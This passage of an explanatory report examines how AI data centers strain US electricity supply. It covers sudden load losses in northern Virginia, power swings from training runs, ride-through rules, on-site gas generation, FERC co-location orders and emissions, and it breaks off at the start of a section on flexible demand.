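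The assessment for the winter of 2025–26 was less alarming. NERC expected every area to have enough supply for a normal winter peak, but warned that extreme cold could cause shortages in Texas, New England, the Northwest and parts of the Southeast. Demand had grown by 20 GW in a year, while available supply had grown by about half as much.

NERC's ten-year assessment relies on demand forecasts from utilities and grid operators, which may include data centers that developers will never build. Among planned power plants, it counts mainly those that are well advanced, so it leaves out many that could open by 2035. Both choices make the gap between demand and supply look larger. The assessment is therefore more reliable as a guide to which regions have the least spare capacity than as a forecast of shortages.

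### China builds ahead of demand

China has expanded its electricity supply much faster than the United States has. The figures below, some of them rounded, come from China's National Energy Administration and the US Energy Information Administration.

| 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added | 53 GW | about 540 GW |
| Electricity used | over 4,000 TWh | about 10,400 TWh |
| Growth in use | roughly 2% | 5% |

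China's electricity use grew by about 500 TWh in 2025, slightly more than the 485 TWh that all the world's data centers used that year. It still added capacity faster than demand grew, so electricity supply does little to limit how many data centers it can build.

Comparing capacity exaggerates the difference between China and the United States. About 435 GW of China's additions were solar and wind, which produce far less electricity over a year than they would at full capacity, and China's total includes small rooftop systems that the American figure leaves out. But China also completed nearly 80 GW of coal plants, which can run at night and in still weather. American developers added more capacity in 2025 than in any year since 2002, and planned 86 GW for 2026. Only about 6 GW of the planned capacity was gas, and most of the rest was solar and batteries.

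Excluding solar and wind, China had about 2,050 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, about 36% more than that summer's record peak demand of about 1,500 GW. PJM's margin is 14.7% even with its wind and solar farms included. The two margins aren't strictly comparable, because power can't move freely across all of China, but the difference is large.

State-owned companies build much of China's generating capacity, with cheap loans from state banks and government targets. They can build a plant before they have customers for it, and an unprofitable one rarely puts them out of business. In PJM, private investors decide whether to build and bear much of the loss if demand doesn't appear. The drawback of China's spare capacity is that coal plants stand idle much of the time and solar farms sometimes have to switch off. The spare capacity also doesn't prevent every shortage. In August 2022, a drought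 cut hydropower output in Sichuan province so severely that the authorities closed factories for days to save power for homes.

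## How do sudden changes in data center demand affect the grid?

Three times since 2024, data centers in northern Virginia have switched to backup power together after a fault on a single power line. In the largest of these events, in July 2026, the grid lost about 3,800 MW of demand in roughly a minute. None of the three caused a blackout, but no national rule yet requires data centers to stay connected through such faults. AI training can also make a data center's demand rise and fall within seconds, which could destabilize the grid, though most of the evidence comes from simulations.

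### Why supply and demand must match every second

American grids use alternating current that completes 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). The generators in gas, coal, nuclear and hydroelectric plants spin in step with it. If a large load suddenly disconnects, the turbines keep driving the generators as hard as before, so they speed up and the frequency rises. If demand jumps, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Plants adjust their output automatically, but that takes seconds.

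Until they do, the weight of the spinning machines limits how fast the frequency can change. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, give a standard approximation for the first moments:

frequency change per second = (lost load × 60 Hz) ÷ (2 × H × S)

S is the combined capacity of the spinning generators. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds they could deliver that capacity using only the energy of their rotation.

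Suppose a grid with 30 GW of spinning generators and an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds suddenly loses 2 GW of load. The formula gives a frequency rise of 0.5 Hz per second, and a detailed simulation by Mughees and colleagues gave 0.46. Grid rules typically require power plants to keep running up to about 60.6 Hz (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025, *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections*). If nothing slowed the rise, the frequency would pass that limit in 1.3 seconds. Plants might then disconnect to protect themselves, which could turn a surplus of power into a shortage.

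That grid is hypothetical and small. The grid that serves Virginia covers most of the eastern United States and Canada, so the same loss would change its frequency much less. Texas has its own, smaller grid, which is more exposed to such losses.

Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a grid, but voltage varies by location. Power flowing along a line lowers the voltage at the far end, and utilities switch on devices called capacitor banks to raise it again. When a large load suddenly disconnects, less power flows and the voltage rises, and the capacitor banks that are still switched on raise it further. If the voltage rises too far, it can damage equipment or cause more customers to disconnect.

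### Six faults in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester (a device that protects equipment from voltage surges) failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. The line's circuit breakers disconnected it within a few hundredths of a second, as they should. They then tried to reconnect it, because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves. This fault persisted, and the three reconnection attempts at each end of the line produced six faults in 82 seconds, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

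Each fault lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and lowered the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centers protect their computers from such dips with uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which take over immediately. Their design determines what happens next.

A UPS with batteries usually returns the computers to grid power soon after the voltage recovers, so the grid loses the load only briefly. Some data centers instead use a flywheel that keeps the power flowing while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch these sites back to the grid by hand. Many sites also move to backup power after a set number of voltage dips within a set time, typically three in a minute, and stay there until someone reconnects them.

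The first three voltage dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of load dropped off and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centers. NERC attributed most of the loss to how the line's repeated attempts to reconnect interacted with the data centers' dip counters. Each system worked as its owner intended, but nobody had checked how they would work together.

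The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, and the voltage reached 107% of normal before operators switched off capacitor banks. Neither threatened the grid, but NERC worried about the precedent because planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant but not for losing so much demand at once.

### The July 2026 event

Demand from data centers in the same area fell by about 1,500 MW again on February 17, 2025. Then, at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a wire pulled loose from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line. Dominion suspects that the fitting overheated because of badly tightened bolts. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) includes preliminary findings from Dominion and PJM.

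| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Peak frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Load back on the grid | After hours, for most of it | Within 30 minutes |

The 2026 loss equaled about 60% of the record loads in the two main data center clusters, in Loudoun and Prince William counties. Sensors detected voltage disturbances from Washington to Chicago, as McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*. PJM told power plants to reduce their output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, less than the 30 minutes NERC's standard allows.

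Dominion's log shows that 2,970 MW of data center load disconnected first. According to PJM, this raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. If so, data centers leaving the grid can cause others to disconnect, and a larger cluster could produce a longer chain of disconnections. But the timing is uncertain, because Dominion put the second loss at 7:57:40, while PJM's readings show nearly the whole drop by 7:56:45.

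Dip counters may have contributed again. The breakers tried to reconnect the line twice, 16 and 21 seconds after the first fault, almost exactly as in 2024. Dominion logged the first large loss three seconds later. PJM says only that the data centers' response to low voltage was the likely cause.

Texas has had more of these events, but smaller ones. ERCOT counted at least 26 between January 2023 and September 2025 in which large computing loads dropped off during routine voltage disturbances, each involving more than 100 MW. Mughees and colleagues attribute them to cryptocurrency mines, so they are not evidence about AI data centers in particular. But they show that computing loads can drop off this way on a second grid, with different owners and equipment. Older industries can also drop load suddenly. In December 2022, a fault in West Texas led roughly 400 facilities, many of them oil and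 gas sites, to drop more than 1,500 MW.

### When thousands of chips work in step

A large AI model trains on thousands of chips at once. Meta used 16,000 to train the largest version of Llama 3. Throughout the run, each chip repeatedly processes its own share of the data at close to full power, then exchanges results with the others. Many chips draw less power during the exchange while they wait for the slowest to finish. The whole system also pauses from time to time to save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that a crash won't destroy weeks of work.

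The chips speed up and slow down together, so their changes in power draw add up. The IEA found that the power draw of AI servers can swing by more than 50% of their rated capacity within a second. Mughees and colleagues describe facilities falling from near full power toward 20–25% within seconds and recovering just as quickly. Answering users' questions causes smaller swings because requests arrive at different times and their fluctuations partly even out.

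Suppose a 500 MW campus cuts its draw by 250 MW in one second, a rate of 15,000 MW per minute. Southern Company, the parent of Georgia Power, limits how fast large loads can change their demand to 20 MW per minute in normal operation. At that rate, the same drop would take 12.5 minutes. On the hypothetical 30 GW grid, the one-second drop would raise the frequency by about 0.06 Hz in the first second. A single drop at one campus would be a nuisance at most, affecting nearby voltage more than frequency, but repeated swings are more worrying.

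Generators in distant regions of a grid can speed up and slow down against each other in cycles that last from one to ten seconds. These natural oscillations normally die out, but a load that rises and falls at the same rhythm can make them grow. The slower phases of AI training can fall in this range. Chips exchange results much faster, every 25 to 50 milliseconds, which could excite other oscillations involving the electronics in data centers and solar farms.

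A 2025 investigation traced a 14.7 Hz oscillation that Dominion observed in northern Virginia to a single data center campus. The oscillation lasted almost two hours and caused visible voltage flicker at three substations. It began shortly after four nearby hydroelectric units reduced their output, which weakened the local grid. The likely cause was an interaction between the campus's power electronics and the weakened grid, rather than the rhythmic power demand of a training run.

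The evidence that training could cause wide-area oscillations is less direct. Researchers have measured swings in chips' power use, and grids naturally oscillate at similar frequencies, but none of the grid disturbances that Mughees and colleagues list has been traced to training. They also simulated a 1 GW data center and weakened the grid around it to a third of its original strength. Disturbances died out more slowly, with the damping ratio falling from 0.227 to 0.150, but every case that stayed within operating limits was stable. The simulation doesn't cover several campuses whose power use swings together, and a different mix of equipment could behave differently.

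### Can data centers stay connected during a fault?

The most direct remedy for the Virginia events is a ride-through requirement, which sets how deep and how long a voltage dip a data center must tolerate without leaving the grid. The computers can still run on batteries briefly, as long as the load returns promptly. ERCOT's 2025 proposal would have required sites to restore at least 90% of their previous power draw within one second after the voltage recovered to 90% of normal. Many battery systems could do this with the right settings, but flywheel systems that need a manual reset could not.

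A requirement to stay connected during voltage dips has to cover both deep dips and repeated ones. Zahedi and colleagues describe a curve from SPP, the grid operator for the Great Plains, that covers dips to about 50% of normal voltage for 0.15 seconds. The 2024 dips were shorter but went as low as 25%, so a site could have met that part of the curve and still disconnected. By 2025, Dominion already required large loads to stay connected through several reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each. The July 2026 event happened anyway, perhaps because many of the sites were older than the rule.

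Data center owners also have reason to switch to backup power early, because doing so protects expensive computers and they bear little of the cost to the grid. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, points out that inside the building a switch to backup counts as a success. The motors in cooling equipment are also sensitive to low voltage. Even so, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers were "disconnecting too early" for a fault that the breakers had cleared normally. PJM had the same trouble with wind and solar farms, and in 2019 it approved voluntary guidelines for their settings.

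Utilities could also make their lines wait longer before reconnecting after a fault. If three dips within a minute trigger a data center's counter, a long enough wait would prevent this by pushing the third dip past the minute. But the line would also stay out of service longer after faults that clear by themselves.

### Smoothing the swings

A ramp limit restricts how fast a customer's power draw can change at the grid connection and lets the owner choose how to comply. Among seven American utilities and grid operators that Zahedi and colleagues compared, only Southern Company had a numerical limit. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alberta's grid operator allows 10 MW per minute and Denmark's allows up to 60. Enforcement depends on how the grid operator measures the ramp. If a campus swings between 250 and 500 MW every second, its one-minute average barely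 changes, so it could pass a test based on that average and still set off an oscillation in the grid. A ramp limit also can't prevent an emergency switch to backup power.

Batteries and capacitors can smooth out these swings. Suppose the 500 MW campus alternates between one second at full power and one second at half power. To keep its draw from the grid at a steady 375 MW, storage would have to absorb 125 MW during each half-power second and release it during the next. That is only about 35 kilowatt-hours, less than many electric car batteries hold, but the equipment has to handle 125 MW and would go through 43,200 cycles a day. Capacitors, which store small amounts of energy and wear out slowly, suit this job better than batteries.

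A lasting drop requires much more storage. If the campus falls from 500 to 250 MW and stays there, it needs to absorb about 26 megawatt-hours to keep within Southern Company's limit. A battery can do that only if it has room to charge. Owners keep backup batteries full in case of an outage, so a backup battery that also absorbs excess power has to be larger.

Software can smooth demand more cheaply by starting groups of chips at slightly different times, capping their power, or giving them meaningless calculations to do while they wait. Staggered starts and power caps can slow training, and the extra calculations waste electricity. If pauses took up 10% of the time and software filled the whole 250 MW gap with extra calculations, the campus would use another 219,000 megawatt-hours a year, raising its use by about 5%. At the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in Epoch AI's cost model, that would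 cost $18 million a year. Software also can't help if a crash stops the chips it controls.

### Models and monitoring

To plan for sudden changes in demand, engineers need to know how each data center will react. Their studies have usually treated data centers as steady loads, which leaves out both sudden transfers to backup power and rapid swings in demand. For its Batch Zero study, ERCOT requires a dynamic model, which includes the settings of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and other protective equipment.

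A model of a data center goes out of date when the owner changes the equipment's software or starts running different work on the chips. Engineers can check the model against data from a real fault, recorded at the grid connection, but even good measurements may not show where an oscillation comes from when several data centers share a substation.

### The rules in late 2026

Texas is furthest ahead on ride-through rules. As of August, ERCOT had recently adopted its rule, according to Henry's *Large Load Risk*. The first sites built to the new standard were about to open in November, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). Alan Cooper runs ON.energy, which supplies battery systems, and argues that firm rules need not slow construction. Until the new sites go through real faults, the evidence that the rule works will come from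 models and tests.

Nationally, NERC began with alerts. It sent the industry recommendations on large loads in 2025, then issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, in May 2026. NERC's draft *Level 3 Alert* (2026) set out actions on modeling, studies, monitoring and protection. But alerts are not enforceable standards, and NERC did not regulate data centers.

On July 16, six days before the largest Virginia event, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file standards for computing loads by the end of the year. NERC drafted three, which Meier (2026) describes in *NERC Computational Load Update*. One covers connection studies and models, which owners must update at least every 13 months. Another requires data centers to share operating data and follow grid operators' instructions. The third requires equipment that records faults. The standards passed their final industry ballot in October, and NERC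 submitted its proposal to FERC in November, as Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

None of the three sets a minimum for ride-through. NERC plans to add one in 2027, and its working group has recommended adapting ERCOT's voltage requirements for the whole country. In September, PJM drafted its own minimum for computing loads of at least 50 MW, and in November it sent FERC a separate proposal on their reliability.

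The NERC standards would apply only to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). In April, NERC had proposed thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. The higher thresholds exempt smaller owners from the paperwork but could leave a gap in coverage. The 1,500 MW lost in July 2024 was spread over about 60 connection points, averaging 25 MW each. Some sites have several connections, though, so many sites may still exceed 50 MW in total.

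NERC also has to decide how the 2027 ride-through standard will treat data centers already running or with signed connection agreements. Changing the settings on existing equipment may be cheap, but replacing a UPS that can't reconnect to the grid automatically is expensive. If the standard exempts those sites, the data centers that disconnected in July 2026 could do so again.

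## Can data centers supply their own power?

A few data centers already supply their own power. In mid-2026, four American sites were running about 2 GW of their own gas generation, and developers had plans for 90 GW or more. On-site gas can start a data center years before a grid connection would, if the developer can get small engines or turbines and a quick air permit. But it usually costs more than grid power, needs many spare units and emits more carbon dioxide. The hyperscalers' best-known nuclear deals, by contrast, are contracts for power that still travels over the grid.

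### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Effect on power lines | Effect on power supply |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated data center with its own plant | No load | No load |
| On-site plant and a grid connection | Depends on how much the site may draw | Depends on how much the site may draw |
| Data center beside an existing plant | Often less load than a distant site | Takes power from other customers |
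| Contract for power over the grid | Full load | Helps only if it adds a plant or saves one from closing |

An isolated data center relieves the grid most, though it still competes with utilities for turbines, gas and electricians.

A site with both a plant and a grid connection relieves the grid only if it gives up the right to draw its full load. Suppose a 500 MW campus builds 600 MW of gas generation but keeps a 500 MW connection. The utility must still have 500 MW ready in case the plant fails, so it burns less fuel but needs just as many lines and power plants. If the campus accepts a 125 MW limit, the utility has to provide only that much, and the campus must cut its load by 375 MW when its plant fails. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) points out that developers call both designs "behind the meter", meaning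 on the customer's side of the utility's meter.

A data center beside an existing plant may need fewer new lines, but diverting 500 MW from that plant leaves the region about as short of power as adding 500 MW of ordinary demand. Texas therefore requires the power to be returned in emergencies. By May 2026 it had approved two such arrangements, including one between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. If ERCOT calls for the power, the data centers must cut their use or switch to backup, and the plants must return their full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

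A power purchase agreement, a contract to buy power delivered over the grid, changes who pays the plant's owner but not where the electricity flows. It can finance a new plant, but the data center still needs a full grid connection.

### How much on-site gas is real?

Estimates of the planned capacity vary by a factor of two. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Michael Thomas counted 59 American data centers with plans for about 90 GW. His company, Cleanview, tracks such projects through permits and satellite images. MIT Technology Review put the total at over 115 GW in October, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026). Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit, put it at 189 GW at midyear, according to Human Progress.

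Estimates of what developers are building also seem to conflict. Thomas found only 1.1 GW of on-site plants under construction, while BloombergNEF had found about 7.5 GW in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). The two may define "under construction" differently, since Thomas separately lists about 7.8 GW of projects where work has begun on the data center but possibly not on the power plant.

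*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), the IEA's April report, used satellite images to track 63 planned plants with 50 GW of capacity. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the share where work had not begun fell from nearly 90% to 75%. About one-fifth had reached land clearing or construction, and the completed share stayed at about 5%.

The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas generation at data centers worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. After allowing for spare units, that would serve 9–20 GW of demand and cover 6–13% of the growth in American data center capacity.

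That forecast may prove low. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 GW placed from April to June 2026, too late for the IEA's report. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells this data, so outsiders can't easily check it. A binding order also doesn't guarantee that a plant will be built, and turbines from failed projects have begun to appear for resale. The next year should settle part of the disagreement. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* projects 5 to 13 GW in operation by the end of 2027, depending on delays.

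### Why a 500 MW campus needs 800 MW of turbines

Data centers typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. Breakdowns and maintenance keep a gas turbine out of service for 5–15% of the year. If one turbine breaks down on a grid, thousands of other generators can cover for it, but a data center campus with no grid connection needs its own spare generators.

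Suppose a campus needs a constant 500 MW and uses 50 MW turbines. Each is available 95% of the time, and they fail independently. The following results show the chance that at least ten are working.

| Turbines | Capacity | Time below full power, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 MW | 3,500 hours |
| 13 | 650 MW | 27 hours |
| 14 | 700 MW | 4 hours |
| 15 | 750 MW | 28 minutes |
| 16 | 800 MW | 3 minutes |

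The campus therefore needs 60% more capacity than demand, which is within the IEA's range of 30–70%. If each turbine were available only 85% of the time, the campus would need about 21.

Spencer and Singh put the cost of 50 MW turbines at $2,500 per kilowatt. Six spares would raise the bill from $1.25 billion to $2 billion. Recovering the extra $750 million over 20 years at 7% interest would add about $25 per megawatt-hour if the campus uses 70% of its maximum power on average. Large industrial customers in Louisiana and Texas can pay as little as $60 per megawatt-hour in total for grid power. Spencer and Singh estimate that on-site power costs more than grid power in much of the country even at 95% availability, and $180–220 per megawatt-hour at 85%.

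Larger turbines cost less per kilowatt, but keeping one as a spare leaves more capacity idle. To meet the same standard with 300 MW turbines, the campus would need six, or 1,800 MW in total. They would cost $2.6 billion, even at the lower price of $1,450 per kilowatt.

Spare turbines don't help if the only gas pipeline fails, so a reliable supply also needs a second pipeline or stored fuel. Batteries are necessary too, because turbines can't follow the rapid power swings of AI training. At Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wore out turbine shafts. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings.

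Developers accept these costs because delay costs more. Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing capacity, or $11.6 million per megawatt each year. At that rate, a 500 MW campus would bring in $5.8 billion a year, so the $750 million for spare turbines equals about seven weeks of revenue.

### Is on-site power faster?

Early projects started sooner by generating their own power. xAI brought mobile gas generators to Memphis in June 2024 and started its first computers by early September. In Virginia, the developer Vantage has run a data center entirely on its own turbines since September 2025, after the local utility said a connection would take many years. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) estimates that a developer who orders equipment carefully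 can start operating off the grid in about 24 months, compared with 48 to 60 months for a grid connection.

Later developers face a longer wait for equipment. New turbines are sold out past 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Buyers can get one sooner by taking over another customer's place in line. In one such sale, the buyer paid 16% above the original price, or 46% with all costs included. Piston engines are easier to get because utilities seldom compete for them.

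Air permits can take a year or more even in the fastest states. Federal rules generally require a full review for a simple-cycle gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. A plant of about 259 MW with good emission controls would reach that limit if it ran all year, so a plant supplying the 500 MW campus would exceed it. The limit is lower in areas with poor air quality, at 100 tons in northern Virginia and 25 in Dallas and Houston. A developer can stay below the limit by agreeing to run the plant less, but that is hard to do when the data center needs power around the clock.

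xAI avoided part of the wait in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from its second Memphis data center. The state let it run trailer-mounted turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit, and opponents are challenging that decision in federal court. Mississippi approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant there in March 2026.

Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus for Oracle and OpenAI, has faced permit and pipeline delays in trying to supply its own power. Its developer applied in November 2025 to build two turbine plants, each with emissions just under the 250-ton limit. State officials objected that they could not enforce caps so close to the limit. After about 7,155 public comments, the developer withdrew the applications in April and switched to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. In August, the state's supreme court paused the permit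 process for the new design. The gas pipeline also missed its August deadline. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full supply in mid-2028.

Even that would be less than three years after the first application, while a large grid connection that needs a new line may take four to seven years. On-site power is therefore often faster where the alternative is a new line and the developer can use engines, fuel cells or secondhand turbines. It has little advantage where the grid needs only a substation, or for a developer who joins the queue for new turbines today. Spencer and Singh doubt that it will be faster if large numbers of data centers use it, because all of them would need the same equipment.

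### Which source could arrive first?

The table gives rough dates for a developer who starts at the end of 2026. The dates for engines and fuel cells come from recent projects, and the date for solar assumes land is available.

| Source | Earliest power | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Rented mobile generators | 2027 | Air permits, few units for rent |
| Fuel cells | Late 2027 or 2028 | Limited factory output |
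| Gas engines | 2028 | Air permits, gas supply |
| Solar with batteries | 2028 or 2029 | Land, long cloudy spells |
| New gas turbines | After 2030 | Manufacturers' backlog |
| Small nuclear reactors | Around 2030 at best | No commercial record |

Fuel cells are easier to permit than turbines. The ones at the Project Jupiter campus would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. But Bloom Energy, which has nearly all the orders, planned to be making only 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, less than Project Jupiter alone needs.

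Solar panels need no air permit or pipeline, but they take up a lot of space. In a sunny place, a 500 MW campus that uses 350 MW on average would need about 1,400 MW of panels, covering roughly 7,000 acres. It would also need about 4,900 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through a 14-hour winter night, and more batteries or a gas plant for cloudy weeks. Solar therefore works better for reducing gas use than as the only source of power.

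Only existing reactors can supply data centers with nuclear power before 2030. From 2024 to early 2026, AI-related companies signed contracts for 7.1 GW from these reactors, and most of the contracts are firm commitments. The companies also have agreements for 45 GW with developers of small modular reactors, which would be built in factories as standard units, but most of these agreements are looser and lack firm financing.

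### What the four companies have done

None of the four hyperscalers is named on Thomas's list of on-site plants running in mid-2026. Of the roughly 2,000 MW listed, xAI had 1,498 MW, the developer Crusoe had 360 MW at an OpenAI campus in Abilene, Texas, and Vantage had 132 MW. The hyperscalers have since signed many deals, but most of the new plants are still planned or under construction.

| Company | Project | Arrangement | Latest reported status |
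|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Two gas plants in Ohio, 400 MW | On-site | Under construction, due by September 2026 |
| Meta | Seven gas plants in Louisiana | Over the grid | Planned |
| Alphabet | Gas turbines in Texas, 930 MW | Isolated | Planned |
| Microsoft | Chevron gas plant in Texas, 2.7 GW | On-site | Under construction |
| Microsoft | Three Mile Island restart, 835 MW | Over the grid | Due in 2027 |
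| Amazon | Gas plant in Pecos County, Texas | On-site | Proposed |
| Amazon | Susquehanna nuclear plant, up to 1,920 MW | Over the grid | Plant running |

The utility Entergy is building gas plants to serve Meta's Louisiana campus, Hyperion, over the grid, so the campus is not supplying its own power. The pipeline for the plants is due in February 2028. The seven plants and three battery sites that 陆 and 吕 report accompany a $40 billion expansion of the campus. They could help meet its demand, but other customers will share the grid and bear some of the risk if Meta needs less power than it expects.

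Alphabet completed its $4.75 billion purchase of Intersect in March 2026, becoming the only large technology company to own a power developer outright. Alphabet now has a team that can build power plants and data centers together, but the purchase itself adds no electricity.

Microsoft's contract will bring back a closed reactor, Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, so it adds supply to PJM. Amazon's contract with Susquehanna, also in Pennsylvania, mostly secures power from a plant that already served PJM. It can help keep the plant open but does little to close PJM's shortfall.

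### FERC's rules for data centers beside power plants

Susquehanna also helped start a dispute over what such data centers should pay to use the grid. In November 2024, FERC rejected an agreement that would have let the plant send more power directly to Amazon's data center next door. PJM's rules were unclear about what service a data center beside a plant had to buy. They also let customers subtract any amount of on-site generation from the demand used to calculate their transmission charges. A 500 MW data center could avoid most of those charges and still rely on the grid when the plant broke down.

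On December 18, 2025, FERC (2025) found the rules unjust and unreasonable and told PJM to write new ones. Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes four options for the data center:

- full firm service, with charges based on its entire demand;
- temporary non-firm service until the upgrades for full service are complete;
- firm service up to a fixed limit;
- non-firm service when the grid has room.

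If the 500 MW data center chooses a firm limit of 100 MW, PJM plans lines and buys capacity for only 100 MW, and the data center pays accordingly. In return, it must install equipment that keeps it from drawing more, even if the neighboring plant suddenly stops. The owner of an existing plant must also pay for any grid upgrades needed before it diverts power to a data center. This protects other customers from that cost but doesn't replace the power they lose.

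FERC largely upheld the order on June 18, 2026, after several parties asked for a rehearing. It extended the new options to data centers that have their own generators behind the meter, according to National Law Review. It also accepted a 50 MW limit on how much demand a customer can subtract at one location, with exceptions for some factories and for contracts in place by the date of the first order. PJM had wanted to end a customer's special service if the customer failed once to cut its demand when told to. FERC instead called for suspension after some first failures and termination after a second.

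The orders give developers a reason to build their own generation, because a site that needs less from the grid will be able to pay for less. But the new services may not start until June 2029.

### Emissions and climate targets

In *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, Day and Chediak (2026) calculated that 99 proposed plants with 126 GW of capacity would emit 318 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. They assumed that the plants would run at an average of 60% of capacity, which is probably too high for off-grid sites because spare units stand idle. If a plant's capacity exceeded its data center's maximum demand by 30–70%, and the data center averaged 70% of that maximum, the plant would run at 41–54% of capacity. At those rates, the 99 plants would emit 220–285 million tonnes a year, or 15–19% of what the American power industry emitted in 2025.

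Most of those plants may never open. If on-site gas serves only the 9–20 GW of demand that the IEA expects by 2030, it would emit about 25 to 60 million tonnes a year under the same assumptions. The IEA projects that emissions from data centers worldwide, including those from the grid power they use, will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of global emissions from electricity.

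On-site plants tend to be dirtier than the grid because developers can't get the most efficient turbines. Day and Chediak's figures imply emissions of 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour, compared with about 0.35 for the average US grid. A 500 MW campus would emit about 1.5 million tonnes a year with its own turbines and 1.1 million at the grid average. The difference may be smaller in practice, since utilities often meet new demand by generating more from gas and coal plants.

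The new plants make the companies' climate targets much harder to reach. Microsoft has promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, and Amazon to reach net zero by 2040. Both told Day and Chediak that their goals had not changed. Yet their two gas plants in West Texas could together emit up to 45 million tonnes a year, just under half the emissions of Washington state, where both companies are based.

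Until now, technology companies have met many of their targets by buying as much renewable electricity each year as they use. A data center can then run on gas at night while its owner counts solar power from the afternoon. Google and Microsoft plan to match their use with low-emission electricity hour by hour by 2030, a much stricter test. Spencer and Singh find that wind, solar and batteries can match up to 80% of hours at about the same cost as annual matching, but matching the remaining hours costs more. Renewable purchases also can't cancel emissions from fuel a company burns in its own plant.

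The long-run emissions of these plants depend on how much they run after the data center gets a grid connection. Charley Daitch, who runs the data center developer Rowan, told S&P Global that on-site gas then "gets used very infrequently", but Musfika Mishi of BloombergNEF warned of "fossil fuel lock-in", according to Newsroom America. xAI scaled back its turbines at Colossus 1 after getting a 150 MW grid connection, then won approval for the much larger permanent plant in Mississippi.

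## Would cutting power use at peak hours free room on the grid?

Grids have a lot of unused capacity outside a few peak hours, and a data center that used less power during those peaks could run on that capacity for the rest of the year. In February 2025, researchers at Duke University estimated that American grids could serve 76 GW of new load this way if the new customers used 0.25% less electricity. That is nearly six times the 13 GW that the four companies' 2026 spending might add worldwide. But the estimate doesn't account for the limits of power lines, and published tests of reducing AI computers' power use have been small. FERC has also rejected PJM's plan to cut power to new data centers first in a shortage.

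### A grid with 85 tight hours

Suppose a grid can serve 1,000 MW, and existing demand reaches that level for only five hours a year. A new data center would draw a constant 100 MW. The table sorts the hours of the year by existing demand.

| Hours a year | Existing demand | With the data center | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 MW | 1,100 MW | 100 MW |
| 20 | 940 MW | 1,040 MW | 40 MW |
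| 60 | 915 MW | 1,015 MW | 15 MW |
| 8,675 | 900 MW or less | 1,000 MW or less | None |

Each year, the data center has to cut its power use by 100 MW for 5 hours, 40 MW for 20 hours and 15 MW for 60 hours. That adds up to 2,200 megawatt-hours, or 0.25% of the 876,000 it could use, the same as shutting down completely for 22 hours. Because most of the cuts are partial, they are spread over 85 hours, and in 80 of those hours the data center keeps at least 60% of its power. Without these cuts, the grid would need another 100 MW of supply, plus reserves, to get through those 85 hours.

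Engineers call a graph of hours ranked this way a load duration curve. A grid with a sharp, brief peak has more room for flexible customers than one with steady demand. If existing demand in the 8,675 ordinary hours averages 520 MW, this grid's average demand is 52% of its peak, which is typical of US grids.

### The Duke estimate

In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) applied the same reasoning to real demand. They used hourly data from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, which match electricity supply and demand in their areas and together cover 95% of US peak demand. They assumed that each area could serve its highest summer and winter peaks from those years. Then they added the same new load to every hour and raised it until the energy needed above those peaks reached a chosen share of the new load's maximum annual use.

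| Share of energy cut | New load | Equivalent hours at zero power | Hours with any cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
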